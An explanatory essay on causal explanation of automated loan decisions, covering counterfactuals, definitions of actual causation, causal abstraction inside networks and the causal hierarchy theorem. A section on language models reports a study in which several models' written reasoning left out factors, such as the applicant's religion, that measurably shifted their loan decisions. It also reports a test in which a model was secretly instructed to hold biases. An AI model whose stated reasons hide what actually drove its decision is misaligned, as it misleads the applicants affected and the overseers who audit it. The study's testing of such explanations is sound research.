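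Sometimes the output changes only if several inputs change at once. Baron then treats the group as a single variable, which satisfies the definition of a cause, and calls each input part of a cause. A correct counterfactual therefore always gives some causal information about the model, and so supports at least partial causal understanding.

Full causal understanding requires all the causes, and Baron finds no guarantee that counterfactuals will reveal them all. A search for the nearest change can miss an input that matters only when it changes a lot. For example, Sara owes 200,000, and perhaps paying off the entire debt would also have got her the loan. Baron imagines a bank that exploits this gap by defining distance so that any change of race counts as further away than a change of income, savings or debt. Its counterfactuals would then never mention race, even when race had caused a refusal.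 An honest bank that reports only changes people can make would also leave race out.

Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one of causes and one of counterfactuals chosen for their practical use. To make the list of causes, the bank would test every input and every group of inputs at all their possible values, and guarantee that the list was complete. Sara could consult the causes when deciding whether to contest the refusal, and the counterfactuals when planning her next application. Because the list of causes might be very long, Baron suggests putting it in a searchable database.

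Compiling it might also take a lot of computation. Six inputs form 63 groups, counting single inputs, and 20 inputs form more than a million. Each group has many combinations of values to try. Baron admits that someone would have to show the computation is feasible.

Baron's definition of a part of a cause is also too broad. Suppose the form asks for the applicant's shoe size, which the formula ignores. Changing her shoe size alone doesn't reverse the refusal, but changing her shoe size and her savings together does. By his definition, her shoe size is then part of a cause. He can avoid this by adding that no smaller group of changes would have reversed the refusal.

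### Two sufficient grounds

Suppose the lender drops its formula and refuses anyone whose income is below 80,000 or whose savings are below 26,000. Our applicant is below both thresholds. If she had met only one of them, the lender would still have refused her because of the other.

Under the but-for test, which lawyers often use, a factor caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. By this test, neither her income nor her savings caused the refusal. Yet the refusal had something to do with her finances, and the test correctly counts the two together as a cause, because the lender would have approved her if both had been high enough.

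Whether her income is a cause depends on how we read Woodward's definition, which holds the other variables fixed "at some value". If we may choose the value, we can fix her savings at 30,000. Raising her income from 75,000 to 80,000 then changes the decision, so income is a cause. Baron quotes Woodward's wording but takes it to mean that the other variables keep their actual values. Her savings then stay at 25,000, no change in her income affects the decision, and income is only part of a cause.

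The more permissive reading suits Woodward's purpose because, as Baron notes, his definition concerns types of event. It covers whether income can affect this lender's decisions, not whether it affected a particular one. For example, suppose the lender refuses a man with an income of 75,000 and savings of 40,000. Savings can affect the lender's decisions about people like him, but his own savings were high enough and had nothing to do with his refusal.

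For particular cases we need a definition of actual causation. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave the best-known one and revised it once, and Halpern later modified it again. Philosophers and computer scientists have written dozens of papers trying to improve on Pearl's account, according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021). In plain words, the version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) has three conditions:

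- The supposed cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
- The outcome would not have occurred if the supposed cause had been different and certain other variables (or none) had kept their actual values.
- No smaller part of the supposed cause meets the previous condition.

*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) identifies the middle condition as the central one. Changing our applicant's income alone doesn't meet it, whether or not we hold her savings at 25,000. Changing her income and savings together does, and both changes are needed. So the cause is her income and savings together, and her low income is part of it. The last condition also excludes her shoe size from the cause.

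Under the two earlier versions, we can give the other variables values they did not have, as long as the outcome would still have occurred with the supposed cause unchanged. With savings set at 30,000, the lender still refuses someone who earns 75,000 but approves someone who earns 80,000. Income and savings therefore each count as a cause on their own. The condition rules out the man's savings of 40,000 as a cause, because he would have been approved at any income high enough for his savings to matter. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones.

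| Test | Verdict on the applicant's income |
|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause |
| Woodward's definition, with savings at their actual value | Not a cause alone, but part of one |
| Woodward's definition, with savings at a value of our choice | A cause |
| Halpern and Pearl's original and updated definitions | A cause |
| Halpern's modified definition | Not a cause alone, but part of one |

People who apply these tests can agree about what the lender would do with any given form but disagree about what to call a cause. The label can have consequences. Suppose one of the two grounds were the applicant's religion and the other her low savings. A lender that relied on the but-for test could say that her religion made no difference. Under every other test in the table, her religion is a cause or part of one.

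The order of a program's checks can matter too. Suppose the software checks income first and checks savings only if the income is high enough. It then refuses our applicant without checking her savings. The but-for test still finds no cause, since with a higher income she would have failed the savings check. Halpern's modified definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the software recorded no failure on savings. A higher income would then have led to approval, so her income alone caused the refusal. But a letter that mentioned only her income would be bad advice, because if she earned more and applied again, she would fail on savings.

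### Single counterfactuals and general equations

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have passed with an income of 80,000 and savings of 26,000, whether it used the rule with two grounds or its old formula with a cut-off of 210,000. At her present income, she could pass under the formula with savings of 27,000, but no amount of savings would be enough under the rule. She can't tell from the counterfactual whether saving more would be enough on its own.

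In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) object to isolated counterfactuals for this reason. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. For all he knows, the model ignores any raise until his salary reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. He doesn't learn how much each input matters or how the inputs interact. On Woodward's account of explanation, he also needs a generalisation describing how the output changes with the inputs.

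White and d'Avila Garcez therefore want explanations to contain an equation as well as counterfactuals. Their method, CLEAR, varies a person's inputs, runs the model on each variation and fits an equation to the outputs, giving more weight to cases close to the person's own. It then compares the equation's predictions with counterfactuals found by running the model. In one case from census data, the model's output would have been 0.57 if the person had been married. The equation predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reported an error of 0.04.

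Two counterfactuals are more informative than one, but they can still fail to determine the equation. Our applicant might learn that an income of 100,000 or savings of 30,000 would have been enough under the original formula. She could wrongly infer that the lender approves only people who reach one of those figures, but an income of 90,000 with savings of 27,000 also scores 225,000.

Even so, the title of White and d'Avila Garcez's paper overstates the objection. Someone who asked why the lender refused her rather than approved her has learned a cause, and the paper itself suggests that a bank customer may need only a chart of the main features and a few counterfactuals. An equation fitted near one person has another problem, which Mittelstadt and colleagues raise about such approximations: it may fail for other inputs. Wachter and colleagues show that these approximations can give widely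 varying estimates of an input's importance, even when the model has only one input. CLEAR's error reports help, but only for the cases it checks.

In an earlier paper on explanatory depth, Buijsman also builds on Woodward's account and recommends replacing the usual counterfactual approach with generalisations. He holds that a generalisation gives a deeper explanation than another if it is more accurate, covers a broader range of cases or uses more abstract variables. For example, "Each extra 1,000 in savings adds 5,000 to the score" covers every applicant, whereas "With savings of 30,000 you would have passed" covers one change to one form. For an image classifier, a generalisation about wing feathers uses more abstract variables than one about pixels.

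Stability is a related idea of Woodward's. Yao (2021) summarises it in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* as a preference for causal relationships that still hold when background circumstances change a great deal.

An explanation of a model also has to cover inputs that nobody has submitted. The rule "approve incomes of 85,000 or more" matches the formula for everyone in the population with two income groups, but it wrongly implies that the model would refuse a low earner who had savings of 30,000.

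### Inside the network

The explanations so far have used only the model's inputs and output. Engineers can also intervene on the computation in between. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a tiny network that has two internal units. Unit A computes income plus twice savings, unit B computes three times savings, and the network adds the two, which gives the same scores as the formula. For our applicant, A is 125,000 and B is 75,000. For a man with an income of 95,000 and savings of 31,000, A is 157,000 and B is 93,000, so his score is 250,000.

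An engineer now runs the network on the woman's form but replaces her value for unit B with the man's. The score rises from 200,000 to 218,000. Since the engineer changed nothing else, the state of unit B is a cause of the score. Researchers do the same with large networks, copying the state of a group of units from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

A swap like this doesn't show what the unit represents. Anyone can read a person's savings off unit B, because it is always three times as large, but B carries only part of what savings contribute to the score. The rest passes through unit A. Savings contribute five times their amount, which for the man is 155,000. An engineer who guessed that B carries the whole contribution would add 155,000 to the applicant's own income of 75,000 and expect a score of 230,000 after the swap. The actual score was 218,000.

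A swap that has no effect is also hard to interpret. The unit may play no part in the output, or another unit may do the same job, so that swapping either one alone changes nothing. The second case is the problem of two sufficient grounds again, and engineers may have to swap several units together to detect it. Copying states between runs can also produce combinations that no real input would, much as drawing inputs independently produces impossible applicants.

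Atticus Geiger and colleagues use such interventions to test whether a simpler causal model is true of a network. Their idea, causal abstraction, needs a high-level model, such as "the score is an income part plus a savings part". It also needs a translation that says which internal states correspond to which high-level values. The high-level model is then an abstraction of the network if two calculations always agree:

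1. Change a high-level variable and work out the result from the high-level model.
2. Make the corresponding change inside the network, run it and translate the result.

Predicting the right output for every ordinary input isn't enough. "An income part plus a savings part" gives the correct score for every applicant, but it fails the test if the translation equates the savings part with unit B. A better translation equates the savings part with five-thirds of B and the income part with A minus two-thirds of B. The engineer must then set A to 137,000 and B to 93,000 to give the applicant the man's savings part without changing her income part. The resulting score is 230,000, as the high-level model implies.

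Whether the description is true of the network therefore depends on the translation, so it matters how complicated a translation researchers allow. If they set no limit, an elaborate translation could do most of the calculating itself, and passing the test would show little about the network.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, consider causal abstraction a promising part of what philosophers call mechanistic explanation. This means finding a system's working parts and showing how they produce the behaviour of the whole. Biologists study organisms this way, and Kästner and Crook think researchers should study complex networks the same way. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images.

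Olah's team found units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. Early units detect simple local patterns, which later units combine into lines and then curves. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The team tested the units on artificial images to check whether they detect particular curved objects rather than curves in general, and found that they respond to curves whatever the colour or filling. One member of the team then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow the same design, and it responded very much like the original. This showed that the proposed mechanism was enough to produce the behaviour, and the traced connections were evidence that InceptionV1 works that way.

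Kästner and Crook also describe CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If somebody sticks a paper label marked "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. An explanation that highlights the label identifies a cause of the output but doesn't show why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Someone who knows about these units can predict that other labels will cause similar mistakes.

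An engineer responsible for CLIP needs this kind of knowledge more than our loan applicant does. The applicant's question about her savings has a correct answer in terms of the model's inputs, and details about internal units would not replace that answer.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A lender could also give the application to a language model, which can write out its reasoning before its decision. The model might write, "I reject this application because the debt is too high," which reads like a loan officer's reason. If the lender offers that sentence as an explanation of the output, it is also a causal claim, and anyone with access to the model can test it by lowering the debt in the application and running the model again.

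If the model still rejects the application, the stated reason may be false, or another factor may have been enough on its own. If the decision changes, the debt was a cause, but the reasoning may have left out other causes. To find those, a tester has to change details that the reasoning does not mention.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested which factors affected the decisions of seven language models on 2,500 loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications. For each type of application, another language model read 30 examples and suggested factors that might affect a decision. The researchers' program then wrote two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without it, and asked the model under test to decide both. If the factor had an effect, then among the pairs that received different decisions, the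 model should favour one version more often than the other.

They reported a factor as an unstated influence if this imbalance was statistically significant and the model had cited the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where its decision changed. Repeating a fact from the application without using it in the argument did not count as citing it. These were the results for loans:

| Factor that raised approvals | Models in which it was an unstated influence | Size of effect, in percentage points |
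|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and rejected the other. Both times, its reasoning concerned the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across all the pairs in which religion changed the decision, the model cited religion in 12.4 per cent of its responses.

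The effects are small. A difference of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications comes to about 92 decisions, so for most applicants, leaving religion out of the explanation was not an omission. The study also ran each version only once. If a model's answers vary from run to run, some pairs will disagree by chance, so a single pair cannot prove that religion caused that particular decision. The imbalance across many pairs does support a claim about the model's decisions in general, but this claim needs some caution too, because a third of the reported effects across the three tasks have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero.

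Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method detected 85 per cent of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. It could still make other errors, because changing a name to suggest another gender may also suggest other things. The researchers removed 42 per cent of the proposed factors because the altered applications were not clean enough, but they accept that some flawed ones may remain.

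In this study, "bias" means any systematic effect on decisions, fair or unfair. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to make it state more of these effects. On the loan task, QwQ-32B, which had this training, had as many unstated influences as a related model without it. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

Demographic facts appeared far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's responses than in those of the other models. One factor related to race appeared in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, its responses tended to describe such facts as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count even a dismissal as a mention, so their method would set aside a factor that a response described as irrelevant but that affected the decision. To catch such a false denial, a tester would have to keep the factor in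 the comparison and check whether changing it changed the decision.

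## What counts as causal understanding of a domain

A tester can change one detail of a loan application at a time and find out what affects a language model's decision without learning why people repay loans. To learn that, she needs a causal understanding of the domain, which consists of true beliefs about what causes what among borrowers and the ability to work out what interventions would do. Baron's distinction between partial and full understanding applies to the causes of a model's output, but people can also understand a domain more or less well.

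### Degrees of understanding

In the lending example, income affects both savings and repayment, but savings do not affect repayment. If people earned 75,000, 80 per cent of them would repay, and if they earned 95,000, 90 per cent would.

| What someone knows | What she can say about borrowers |
|---|---|
| Which variables matter | Income and savings both help to predict repayment |
| The direction of influence | Income affects savings, and savings do not affect income or repayment |
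| The effects of interventions | Raising incomes from 75,000 to 95,000 would raise repayment by 10 points |
| What would have happened in a single case | This borrower defaulted, but on a higher income he would have repaid |
| The mechanism | How a higher income leads to instalments paid on time |
| Where the relations stop holding | Above some income, a further raise makes little difference |

Someone who knows only which variables predict repayment can forecast it, as the lender's model does. If she also knows the direction of influence, she can tell that topping up people's savings won't reduce defaults, even if she doesn't know how much a raise would help.

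Even a randomised experiment may not show what would have happened in a single case. Suppose a man who earned 75,000 defaulted, and we ask whether he would have repaid on 95,000. Out of 100 people like him, 20 would default on the lower income and 10 on the higher one. If a higher income never makes anyone default, those 10 are among the 20, and the chance that he would have repaid is 50 per cent. But a higher income might lead some people to take on other debts and default. If all 10 are people of this kind, who would have repaid on 75,000, then all 20 who default on 75,000 would have repaid on 95,000, and his chance is 100 per cent. An experiment that assigned incomes at random would find repayment rates of 80 and 90 per cent in both scenarios. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes questions about interventions as typically looking forward, while counterfactual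 questions look back at events that have already occurred.

The mechanism is the series of steps between cause and effect. A household pays for rent and food, and the instalment comes out of what remains. A household with 300 left after the instalment can pay for a 200 repair, but one with only 100 left may miss the next payment. Someone who knows this can predict that a rent rise would increase defaults, even though the lender's records don't include rent.

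The relations also have limits. Between 75,000 and 95,000, repayment rises by half a point for each extra 1,000 of income. If this continued, the rate would exceed 100 per cent above 115,000, which is impossible, so the relation has to weaken somewhere. It might also change in a recession. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under some range of changes, including interventions on its own variables. Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation can be causal without holding everywhere. The link between savings and repayment fails this test because it disappears when someone intervenes on savings.

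People don't have to acquire these kinds of knowledge in the table's order. A debt adviser who has watched hundreds of families miss payments may know the mechanism well but not the rates. Someone with the true causal model that Karimi treats as the standard could answer every question in the table, but nobody has such a model for real borrowers.

### Which degree deserves the name

Aristotle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why. In *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025) apply this distinction to AI and retell his example. We can infer that the planets are near from the fact that, unlike the distant stars, they do not twinkle. The planets do not twinkle because they are near, so this inference reaches a true conclusion by reasoning from effect to cause, as we do when we deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow.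 Eelink and colleagues argue that only knowing why lets us predict the effects of interventions.

Duncan Pritchard rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that understanding why something happened is simply knowing its cause. In his best-known example, a house burns down and a father tells his young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy now knows the cause, but he does not understand why the house burned down because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He lacks an explanatory story that links the cause to the effect. Pritchard also thinks that a person can understand why something happened even when luck prevents her true belief about its cause from being knowledge. He concludes that understanding is a cognitive achievement.

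Alison Hills describes the missing element as a set of abilities. On her view, someone who understands why p can explain why p, infer p from the information that explains it, and do the same in similar cases. The last ability matters most for lending. An official may have memorised "low income causes default", and even the rates of 80 and 90 per cent, but if she cannot say anything about how a rent rise or a cut in working hours would affect default, she is in much the same position as the boy.

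The ability to predict the effects of interventions seems necessary, but a memorised table of effects is not enough. The official needs to know enough of the mechanism to deal with similar cases, and roughly where the relations stop holding. She doesn't need to know every step, just as the boy could understand the fire without learning the chemistry of combustion. Requiring her to answer questions about single cases would be too strict, because even the best possible experiment can leave those questions open.

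### Must all the beliefs be true?

In the lending example, people save 30 per cent of their income plus a personal remainder, though no real population behaves exactly like this. Scientists also explain the behaviour of gases with models in which molecules have no size. Catherine Elgin concludes that a model can provide understanding without being wholly true, as long as it is "true enough". Others, such as Michael Strevens, maintain that understanding requires truth. They reply that we learn something true from an idealisation, namely that the factor it leaves out makes no difference to what we are explaining.

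Some falsehoods damage causal understanding much more than others. If people really save 29 per cent of any raise, the lending example is slightly wrong about how a raise would affect their savings. But someone who falsely believes that savings cause repayment would expect the top-up scheme to reduce defaults, when it would have no effect on them.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez wants the field to drop the word "explanation" and speak of "understandable" rather than "explainable" AI. A scientific explanation must be true, he says, whereas the simplified approximations common in explainable AI are always false somewhere. He would ask whether people can use what they are given, for instance to predict, improve or exploit a system. Researchers can test for these abilities because people display them openly. He admits that a person can know the cause of something without understanding it. His example,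 borrowed from Henk de Regt, is a student who can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has no model of how it does so.

Páez's proposal usefully makes understanding measurable, but his arguments against requiring truth are less convincing. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, whose account he builds on, equate understanding with the ability to draw correct what-if inferences, and they require truth. Páez objects that many counterfactuals can't be verified, but a belief can be true even if nobody can check it. He also claims that nobody can truly explain a deep network's output, because nobody can verify the network's weights. Yet the lender can open the file and read them. Páez notes that many settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well, but this doesn't make it uncertain which setting the lender's network has.

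The experiments he cites also had mixed results. In one, by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw a system's rules became better at identifying the factor that determined its advice, but not at predicting its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals improved neither ability.

Páez also says that a simplified model should be "causal enough" for its users, and that spurious correlations are more acceptable in some contexts than in others. This standard works if we distinguish the model from the domain. "The lender approves people who have saved 28,000 or more" may be good enough for predicting the lender's decisions, but it is not causal enough for a charity that wants to prevent defaults.

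### Why prediction is not enough

Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* discusses a model, examined by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicts whether patients with pneumonia will die. The model assigns a lower risk to patients who also have asthma. These patients did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction is right as long as doctors keep doing this, but if the hospital relied on it to send asthma patients home, more of them would die.

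A larger set of the same records would not have corrected the mistake. To see why, suppose that three variables are connected in one of these ways:

- Chain: A → B → C
- Fork: A ← B → C
- Collider: A → B ← C

In a chain, the probability of any combination of values is P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b). In a fork, it is P(b) × P(a | b) × P(c | b). The two formulas are equal because P(a) × P(b | a) and P(b) × P(a | b) both equal P(a, b), the probability that a and b occur together. A fork can therefore produce any data that a chain can. In both, A and C are independent once we know B.

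In the lending example, let A be savings, B income and C repayment. As before, half the applicants earn 75,000 and half earn 95,000. This time savings follow income only loosely, and 80 per cent of the higher earners and 20 per cent of the lower earners have large savings. In the fork, income affects savings, while in the chain, savings affect income, perhaps because people with savings can wait for a better job.

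| Repayment rate | Fork | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Among people who have large savings | 88% | 88% |
| Among people who have small savings | 82% | 82% |
| If an intervention gave everyone large savings | 85% | 88% |
| If an intervention gave everyone small savings | 85% | 82% |

The lender's records contain only the first two rows.

A collider leaves a different pattern. Its formula is P(a) × P(c) × P(b | a, c), so A and C are independent at first and usually become related once we look only at cases with the same B. For example, imagine a lender that approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Half the applicants have a high income, and half of each income group have a guarantor, so the two are unrelated. But among the people whom the lender approves, everyone with a low income has a guarantor, compared with half of those with a high income. An analyst who finds this pattern can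 rule out the chain and the fork, provided that there are no hidden common causes and no influences that happen to cancel out exactly. (The example is also a warning to lenders, because their repayment records cover only the people they approved, and may therefore show relations that don't exist among applicants.)

Some computer programs use these patterns to draw causal diagrams. They start by connecting every pair of variables, then remove the connection between any two that are independent, perhaps after taking other variables into account. They mark the colliders, then add any arrow whose reversal would create a collider that the data have ruled out. This often leaves some connections without a direction. With only two variables, independence tests can never determine the direction. Other programs score whole diagrams by how well they fit the data and always return a complete one, but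 they make mistakes. Buijsman reports that one such method, run 100 times on the same data, found a true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The trouble with chains and forks is one case of a much more general problem. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, divide questions into three layers, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining. "What does a symptom tell us about the disease?" belongs to seeing, "Will aspirin cure my headache?" to doing, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" to imagining. The answers in a higher layer settle those in the layers below it. But according to the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every structural causal model, there is another that gives the same answers throughout one layer but a different answer somewhere in the layer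 above.

"Almost every" is meant here in a technical sense. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, but some exist between doing and imagining. For example, if Y always copies X, experiments are enough to settle every case.

The theorem also covers cases where the data show no correlation at all. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that half the patients receive, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. It looks useless, but suppose there are four equally common types of patient:

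| Type of patient | Treated? | Recovered? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovers anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never recovers | Yes | No | No |
| Recovers only with treatment | No | No | Yes |

Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent. The treatment looks useless because the only patients it could help did not receive it.

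Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. Answers about a higher layer have to draw on something besides data from a lower one, such as experiments. If a charity gave large savings to randomly chosen people, a repayment rate of 85 per cent would favour the fork, while 88 per cent would favour the chain. But experiments can be too expensive or clearly unethical. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) points out that researchers cannot cause stress in pregnant women to observe its effects on the fetus.

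Background assumptions are the other source. A researcher who is confident of the fork can calculate the effect of large savings from the records alone. She weights the repayment rate of large savers at each income by that income's share of all applicants: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 90 = 85. If she assumed the chain, she would read 88 directly from the records. Her result depends on the diagram, so she needs a reason for choosing it, such as evidence that people's incomes were settled before they began to save.

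### Who has to understand?

The people involved in an automated decision need to understand different things about the domain. The model's builders choose its inputs and decide when it is out of date, so they need to know which factors influence which others, and under what conditions. The official who uses the model needs to know enough about the mechanism to deal with unusual cases, such as an applicant whose savings are low because she has just paid off another debt. The applicant mainly needs to know the effects of changes she could make.

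A lender's economist can understand all this even if its officials don't. If the economist tells the officials only that income matters, they learn a cause, as Pritchard's boy did, but can't do much with it.

The model might also understand the domain, at least in some sense. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must make decisions without further training. They prove that if its decisions are nearly optimal across a large enough set of changes, anyone who can query them can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best decisions, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and when its decisions are optimal, the reconstructed model is exact.

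We can illustrate the proof with a program that must accept or refuse a whole group of borrowers without seeing their forms. The lender gains 16 on each loan that is repaid and loses 84 on each default, so lending is profitable if more than 84 per cent repay. We tell the program that an intervention has set everyone's income to 75,000, and that with probability q a guarantor will make sure all the loans are repaid. The expected repayment rate is then 80 + 20q per cent, so a perfect program refuses when q is below 0.2 and lends when it is above. We can infer the 80 per cent repayment rate without a guarantor from this switch, without seeing any repayment records. If we add that someone has also set everyone's savings to 31,000, and the program still switches at 0.2, we learn that these savings have no effect of their own.

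The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent copes with interventions on every variable that affects its success, including variables it cannot observe, and with random mixtures of such interventions.
- Its decision does not affect the outcome by changing the environment. A program that only predicts repayment satisfies this, but a program that sets interest rates may not, because a high rate can itself cause a default.
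- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which some variable has no effect on the agent's expected success.

Telling the agent what has changed only makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much as one that is told. Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

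The theorem doesn't apply to the lender's model, because the model learned from one population and may never have had to adapt to another. The follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), likewise shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not learn how its actions change its environment. Even for a robust agent, the theorem shows only that its decisions contain the same information as a causal model. That might be enough for Ylikoski, who judges understanding by performance, but Hills also requires the ability to give explanations.

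Language models are harder to assess. They learn from text, which includes reports of experiments, so the causal hierarchy theorem does not show that they must lack causal knowledge. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) reports that recent benchmarks find uneven causal reasoning in language models, and it offers a partial explanation. In some families of systems with n variables, a fixed amount of information is enough to answer every observational question, but the amount needed to answer every interventional question grows with n². A model trained only to predict observations in such a system could therefore predict perfectly without learning what interventions would do. This result concerns worst cases and does not measure any particular language model.

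High scores also need careful interpretation. Richens and Everitt note that language models had the best results on some causal benchmarks by 2023, but that researchers disagreed about whether this was genuine causal reasoning. A model can answer "Does smoking cause cancer?" by recalling a sentence. A question about invented variables, with the causal diagram supplied, better tests whether the model can work out the effect of an intervention.

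### Learning about a domain from a model

A model may help people understand a domain even if it understands nothing itself. Emily Sullivan argues that an opaque model can do this if "link uncertainty" is low, meaning that solid scientific evidence connects the model to the phenomenon it is about. She gives the example of a network that classifies skin lesions, which can aid understanding because doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected with cancer. She thinks the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of such evidence rather than a model's complexity.

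Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding. They argue that people also need to understand a network to explain a phenomenon with it. Buijsman agrees with their criticism and adds an example from cosmology. A network called PkANN reproduces the results of physical simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe, with an error of less than 1 per cent. Its link to the phenomenon is excellent, but Buijsman thinks that the explanation comes from the physics behind the simulations, and that PkANN only makes the calculation faster.

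The lender's model has a similar weakness. Economists could collect strong evidence that income and savings are connected with repayment, but they still could not learn from the formula that savings have no effect. Low link uncertainty helps with causal understanding only if the evidence concerns causes.

Buijsman is more optimistic about machine learning used within causal inference. Once researchers have a causal diagram, they can use double machine learning to estimate the size of an effect. To find out whether savings affect repayment, an economist trains one model to predict savings from income and another to predict repayment from income. She then checks whether people who have saved more than the first model predicts also repay more often than the second predicts. In the lending example they don't, so the estimated effect is zero.

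That answer is right only if the fork is the true diagram. If savings instead affect repayment by raising income, as in the chain, large savings raise the repayment rate from 82 to 88 per cent. The same calculation would still give zero, because it removes the effect that savings have through income.

When the diagram is sound, the results can be informative. Buijsman describes a study of chemicals that help to break up oil spills. Researchers used double machine learning to estimate the effect for each arrow in a diagram and found that the chemicals increase the number and activity of microbes, which degrade the oil faster. The chemicals sped up degradation in very salty water but slowed it where the salinity was low. These results include the effect of an intervention, part of the mechanism and a limit on where the relation holds, which is more than a forecast of how much oil will remain.

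For ordinary predictive models, Buijsman suggests extracting a simpler set of structural equations and treating them as a hypothesis about the domain. Equations extracted from the pneumonia model would imply that asthma protects patients. Doctors could discover the effect of intensive care by checking this against what happens on the wards, but not from the model alone.

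## Acting on an explanation

Our applicant can learn why the lender refused her without knowing anything about what makes people repay. But she probably still wants the loan, so she will use whatever the lender tells her to decide what to do next. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that this use of explanations brings in the domain. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People use explanations of automated decisions to decide what to do.
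2. Their actions take place in the domain, where changing one thing can change others.
3. So nobody can tell what an action will achieve without knowing what causes what in the domain.
4. An explanation that guides action therefore has to draw on causal knowledge of the domain.

Beckers applies this argument only to explanations that guide action. He thinks a feature attribution is appropriate if someone wants to know why a model gave a certain output for a certain input. So the argument can't show that every explanation of an automated decision needs causal knowledge of the domain.

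Beckers illustrates the argument by adding safety deposit boxes to the lending example. Customers with more than 1,000,000 in savings rent a box at the bank, and all of them easily pass the lender's test. A program that predicts the lender's decisions could therefore treat a box as a perfectly reliable sign of approval. But advising our applicant to rent one would be absurd, because the lender's formula doesn't include boxes.

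### What a raise would do

Recourse consists of actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. According to one counterfactual explanation, our applicant would have passed with an income of 100,000 and her present savings of 25,000. As advice, the lender would tell her to raise her income by 25,000.

But income affects savings, since people in the example save 30 per cent of their income plus a personal remainder. Each extra 1,000 of income adds 1,000 to her score directly and another 1,500 through savings (5 × 300), or 2,500 in all. She is 25,000 short, so a raise of 10,000 is enough:

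85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

The lender's advice would work, but the raise it recommends is two and a half times as large as the one she needs. If she followed the advice, her savings would grow to 32,500 and her score to 262,500.

Karimi and colleagues, who devised the original example, treat an action as an intervention in the domain. They look for the smallest intervention that reverses the decision once its effects on the other inputs are included. To compare sizes, they divide the change a person makes to an input by that input's range. By this measure, the raise of 10,000 is about half the size of adding 5,000 to her savings, although the form with the extra savings is closer to her present one. The easiest way to get approved may therefore not lead to the nearest approved form.

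Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. A model had rated a 32-year-old man a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual changed only his age, to 38, so he would have to wait six years. The causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. They put the reduction in effort at 42 per cent. Across 50 people, advice taken from counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal advice for one type of model and 65 per cent more for another. These figures depend on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed and on equations they fitted to the data. The researchers did not check whether real customers who followed the advice got their loans.

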